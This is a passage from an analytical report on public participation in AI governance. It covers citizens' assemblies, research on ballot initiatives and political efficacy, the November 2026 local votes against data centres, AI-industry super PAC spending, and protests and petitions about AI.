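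Some decisions about AI are more urgent than others. The decision to release a particular model may take only weeks, so an assembly starting from nothing would be too late. A rule that staff must tell residents when an email comes from AI is less urgent, because it will make just as much sense next year, even if a different model writes the email. Most of the Snohomish proposals are lasting rules like this one, and members recommended a permanent oversight board for later questions.

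Organisers could also select and brief, say, 500 people in advance, then call 40 of them at a few days' notice when a decision came up. Courts similarly keep lists of potential jurors. Online exercises are faster still. The Collective Intelligence Project's sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, but people can't learn much about a difficult subject in that time.

Secrecy is a harder problem because someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may need to see test results that would help criminals, or designs that a company wants to keep from its rivals. Jurors sometimes hear confidential evidence, and assembly members could do so under similar rules. But then they couldn't fully explain their decision, and the public would have to trust the 40 members as it now has to trust the company.

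One solution, which Rose suggests, is for the public to set values and priorities while experts handle technical and national security questions. For example, an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable in return for better medicines, and evaluators with access to secret tests could judge whether a model stays within that limit. Landemore and Tang's proposal seems to rely on a similar division of work, since their assembly would work alongside evaluators.

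The Snohomish debate over error rates shows that values can be hard to separate from technical facts. A sensible choice between a 5% and a 15% limit depends not only on values but also on how often human staff make mistakes and how serious each mistake is. If staff are wrong 20% of the time, a 5% limit could force the county to drop a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do. A county government has no need to keep these facts secret, but no county staff were in the room for members to ask.

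## Ballot measures, local disputes and campaigns over AI

Much of the recent public action on AI began without an invitation from a government or company, unlike consultations and citizens' assemblies. In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, more than half of them started by citizens rather than officials. The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40. Many of these votes are binding, unlike an assembly's recommendations, so one might expect voters to feel more influential.

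### What voting on policy does to people

In about half of the American states, citizens can put a proposed law, called an initiative, on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. The political theorist Carole Pateman argued that taking part in decisions teaches people to be confident and capable citizens. Bowler and Donovan (2002), in *Democracy, Institutions and Attitudes about Citizen Influence on Government*, tested a version of this idea with a 1992 national survey. They counted the initiatives each state had voted on since it first allowed them, from none in New York to 232 in California and 274 in Oregon.

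| | Average score | California, compared with a state that has no initiatives | One more step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficacy | 11.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| External efficacy | 5.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

*One step of education is, for example, the difference between a two-year and a four-year degree. The estimates account for age, gender, race, party and other traits.*

By these estimates, living in a state like California is associated with as much extra internal efficacy as one and a half additional steps of education, and as much extra external efficacy as nearly five. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because education is only weakly related to external efficacy.

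Later research casts doubt on both results. An analysis of surveys from elections between 1978 and 2004 found no effect of initiatives on either kind of efficacy. The estimate for voters was positive in 26 of 52 tests, the share expected by chance. Initiatives raised turnout in six of seven midterm elections, but not in presidential ones. Going from no initiatives to the largest number raised a person's chance of voting in a midterm by about 8 percentage points on average, or 5 after accounting for differences in states' political culture.

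In *Initiatives without Engagement*, Dyck and Lascher also conclude that initiatives sometimes bring people to the polls without making them more trusting, more knowledgeable or more confident in their influence. They think initiatives mainly create conflict. That would explain how turnout can rise while efficacy stays the same, since a bitter campaign gives people something to vote against even if they still think politicians ignore them.

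The studies probably disagree mainly because Bowler and Donovan had data from only one election. If decades of initiatives made people more confident, the effect should also appear in other years. Their survey also covered 1,126 people but only 33 states, 13 of which allowed initiatives, and they used an ordinary regression, which overstates certainty about state-level effects. The later analysis corrected for this but found that the correction made little difference in surveys of this size. Bowler and Donovan's results were also less consistent when they recorded only whether a state allowed initiatives, and not how often it used them. They acknowledge that confidence may lead citizens to use initiatives more, rather than the reverse.

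An average effect near zero could hide gains for some people and losses for others. Initiatives have sometimes targeted policies that help minorities, such as affirmative action. In Bowler and Donovan's data, white respondents in California scored about 0.3 points higher than those in states without initiatives on a five-point scale of whether they think officials care what they think. Non-white respondents in California scored about 0.4 points lower than those in states without initiatives, though the evidence that the two groups differed was weak.

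All this makes it risky to credit referendums for the unusually high share of Swiss people who feel they have a say. Switzerland is also rich and gives its local governments a lot of power. But the American results don't rule out an effect in Switzerland. American initiatives exist only in states and localities, while survey questions ask about "the government", which many people will take to mean the federal government. A Californian who feels more powerful in state politics than in national politics can give only one answer to the standard question. Swiss voters can overturn national laws, so the question and the vote concern the same government. However, even a national vote on a major question may not raise efficacy. Research that Bowler and Donovan cite found that people learned from Canada's 1992 constitutional referendum but gained no efficacy.

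Participatory budgeting also seems to raise turnout. In New York City, residents of some council districts propose local projects, such as school repairs, and vote on which to fund. Carolina Johnson, Jacob Carlson and Sonya Reynolds matched people who had taken part with similar voters in districts without the programme. They estimated that taking part raised the chance of voting in regular elections by about 8 percentage points, with larger effects among young and poorer people. Matching can't rule out that these people were already becoming more interested in politics, and the study didn't measure political efficacy.

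### Opposition to data centres

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centre projects in the United States. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

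These totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a few huge projects can change them a lot. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate of $98 billion for one quarter of 2025. If that figure and the annual total are both right, the other three quarters totaled only $58 billion.

The number of opposition groups is a better measure of participation than the value of the projects. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), although nobody has counted their members. The groups were active in 49 states, and Data Center Watch (2026) reports that statewide and national organisations had begun to join them. It also suggests that communities have learned a common set of tactics from one another.

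Local votes spread even faster. In March 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed about five local measures expected that year, along with a proposed statewide ban in Ohio on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. By November there were 41 local measures, and several Ohio towns had voted on bans with the same limit.

Similar disputes have taken place outside the United States. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the council approved a very large data centre for Meta in December 2021. A local party that opposed the plan came first in the town's elections the following March, and Meta dropped the project in July. The election may not have been decisive, because the Dutch Senate had also asked the government to hold back land that the project needed. In Santiago, Chile, residents of the Cerrillos district objected to the amount of water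 a planned Google data centre would use. An environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design, a change the residents may have helped bring about.

### Why a building draws people in

Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter, says in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on doors in northern Florida before the election. Residents also worry about water, noise and pollution. Davis sees the choice of sites as a matter of environmental justice, because companies often build in Black and other marginalised communities. In Memphis, Black-led groups had earlier challenged both the pollution from a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI and the lack of public oversight.

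The officials who decide on a permit are also local. Residents can find out who sits on the planning board and when it meets, and they can vote against the councillors who appointed it. Someone worried about the next AI model has no meeting to attend and may not know who will decide when to release it.

A vote is also more likely to decide the result when the electorate is small. Suppose Ruth, the retired engineer who saw little point in commenting on an AI rule, lives in a township where 1,000 people will vote on a ban. Each side expects to get between 47% and 53%. Her chance of casting the deciding vote is then about 1 in 120, a thousand times higher than in an equally close election with a million voters. If the data centre would cost her 6,000 dollars in higher bills and a lower house price, voting is worth about 50 dollars to her, even if she considers only her own interests.

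That calculation doesn't fit most of the votes in November, because few were close. In Alhambra, California, about 82% voted for a ban, so no single ballot had a realistic chance of deciding the result. Many people were at the polls for the midterm elections anyway, and marking one more box took a few seconds. Others may have voted out of anger or duty, as people do in national elections.

Organisers have more reason to think that their effort matters, since there may be no vote without them. In Trenton, Ohio, Barry Blankenship led a residents' group that formed in response to two data centre projects. Costello and Nissley (2026) report in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* that its members gathered signatures to put a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts on the ballot. Victories like theirs could also raise collective efficacy in other towns, where residents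 see that people like them have won. This would help explain why the number of votes grew so quickly, though the growing number of proposed data centres may also be a reason.

### What Americans voted for in November 2026

The 41 measures ranged from permanent bans to non-binding votes. The table's counts come from Williams (2026), *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, which summarises an analysis by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

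| Result | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | Edgewater, Florida, with about 77% in favour |
| Partial ban approved | 12 | Conneaut, Ohio, for data centres above 25 megawatts |
| Temporary halt approved | 3 | Six months in each of three Maine communities |
| Other restriction or statement of opposition approved | 7 | Grove City, Ohio, where voters must now approve certain large developments |
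| Proposal to allow or help data centres rejected | 13 | Wilmington, Ohio, which refused to rezone four properties |
| Extra review of new developments rejected | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

The distinction between full and partial bans is uncertain. Williams counts three full bans in Ohio, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans.

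Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, and 83% in Chouteau Township opposed allowing data centres for AI. These results are among the most lopsided, but both votes were advisory, so officials may still approve a project.

Other measures give residents a continuing role instead of settling the question once. In Grove City, voters must approve projects that use more than 50 acres, at least 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Earlier in the year, Port Washington, Wisconsin, adopted a similar rule for large developments that depend on a particular kind of tax financing. Voters passed it 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

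Across the November measures, 77% of voters opposed data centre development. These voters don't represent all Americans, because votes take place mainly where somebody is already angry enough to collect signatures. The 41 results also aren't independent, since four came from Wilmington and several others from neighbouring townships in Illinois. But the opposition extends beyond those places. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

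Residents of Hanover Township, Pennsylvania, voted 482 to 443 against adding two supervisors to the township board, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Hanover Township supervisors ballot measure fails* (2026). Supporters had hoped a larger board would give residents more say over a proposed 350-megawatt data centre. The count of 41 doesn't include this vote because the ballot question was about the number of supervisors. Some voters may have opposed the data centre but seen no reason to pay for two more officials. People seem more willing to vote against a building than to change how decisions are made.

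No published comparison shows whether the measures raised turnout. They were on the same ballot as the midterms, so vote totals alone don't show how many people voted because of a data centre. Comparing turnout with that of similar towns that had a contested project but no measure would give a better estimate. Earlier research on initiatives suggests a modest increase in a midterm election like that of November 2026.

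### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls after the election seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But Miller cites a nationwide poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote.

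Both results can be right if one poll asked people to choose among issues and the other asked them to rate AI separately. A voter whose electricity bill has doubled might choose the cost of living as her main issue and also call data centres a major factor. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 40% of voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 30% named the state of democracy, which left about 30% for all other issues, including AI.

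AI ranked much higher when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, with AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Few people chose a candidate because of AI, but many apparently want the winner to regulate it. An issue that hardly affects the vote for a senator, who takes dozens of positions, can therefore matter a great deal when people vote on it alone.

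It is also unclear how much the votes on data centres were about AI. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and worried about surveillance. When he pointed out that data centres run services such as Netflix and GPS, they replied that these already worked well and asked why more should be built. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard people complain more about a world that was "less and less in their control" than about anything specific. That sounds like low efficacy, and a local ballot measure gave some of these people a way to act. But a data centre's use of electricity and water is also a good reason to oppose it, whatever one thinks of AI.

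Support for the restrictions crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said Democratic and Republican areas differed little in how they voted on data centres. Opinions on whether the federal government can regulate AI depend heavily on which party is in power, but in a dispute over a particular site, neighbours from both parties can oppose the same project.

### Candidates and campaign money

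Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The ones funded by the AI industry belonged to two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

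Nearly 30% of the money went into a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not produce a winner who opposed regulation.

In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a main theme of his campaign and defeated the sitting senator, Jon Husted.

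Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. This is weak evidence of a revolt against the industry, because Democrats won control of Congress and many of these Republicans might have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races. It may have done so in a close contest like Ohio's, but the result alone doesn't establish this, because Brown ran in a year that was good for his party and might have done as well without talking about data centres.

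Politicians may respond to such anger before anyone votes. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, but if they were responding to voters, residents influenced both governors regardless of the result. That motive is Mamo's interpretation, since he hadn't seen either campaign's private polls.

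### Petitions, letters and protests

Campaigns about AI models themselves have mostly taken other forms. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 100,000 people signed. The number shows that concern is widespread, but signing takes a minute, so it doesn't show whether many people would do anything harder.

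Protests have been much smaller. In June 2025, the campaign group PauseAI brought about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office, where they accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released a new model. Two months later, 60 British politicians signed an open letter making the same complaint. The protesters had no vote, but they partly made up for this by pointing to a specific promise and finding legislators willing to take up their case. The letter had no legal force, however, and Google DeepMind maintained that it was keeping its commitments.

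Pressure on legislators has had a clearer result. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. Parents' groups and other campaigners had opposed the limit, but so had 40 state attorneys general and many state legislators, who stood to lose some of their power, so the vote doesn't show how much ordinary citizens contributed to the result.

Concern about AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, and in October demonstrators gathered in Seattle to oppose AI projects. There appears to be no reliable count of protests, petitions or letters to legislators before and after September, so it is impossible to say whether the concern led more people to act. Legislators' offices record the letters they receive, and would help answer the question by publishing monthly totals by subject.

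### Did campaigners change what happened?

Binding votes are the clearest cases. If a town bans data centres, a developer can't build one there unless a court or the state overrules the ban. But a ban changes nothing where nobody planned to build, so Trenton's vote matters more because it followed actual proposals.

The evidence on delays is weaker. Data Center Watch attributes the $130 billion in blocked or delayed projects to local opposition, but a project can run into several problems at once. Data Center Frontier cites an estimate by Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due in 2026 may be late, for reasons including a lack of electricity, slow permits and opposition. If a company has no power connection until 2028, residents who delay its permit until 2027 haven't delayed the data centre. A better estimate would compare contested projects with similar unopposed ones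 that had the same wait for electricity.

Stopping a data centre also doesn't necessarily stop the computing, because a company that loses in one Ohio town can try another town or another country. Opposition groups in 49 states make moving more expensive, and a widespread shortage of sites could slow AI development. But it would slow every use of the buildings, from hospital records to the most capable models. None of the 41 measures required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or gave anyone a say over its release.

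Local campaigns are therefore more likely to influence decisions about frontier models through politicians. A governor or senator who has seen voters reject data centres may be readier to support broader AI regulation, and the Cygnal poll suggests that many voters would welcome it. But politicians could also satisfy residents by making companies pay for their own electricity, without regulating the models. Mamo warns against treating the local votes as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment.

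It is also unclear whether winning a local vote makes people feel more able to influence AI policy. They might conclude that organising works in general, or only that it works on the town council. Researchers could study this by comparing towns where a campaign narrowly collected enough signatures for a vote with towns where one narrowly failed, often because of a few dozen invalid names. Residents of both should otherwise be similar, so researchers could ask them how much say they think they have over data centres, AI law and what AI companies do.
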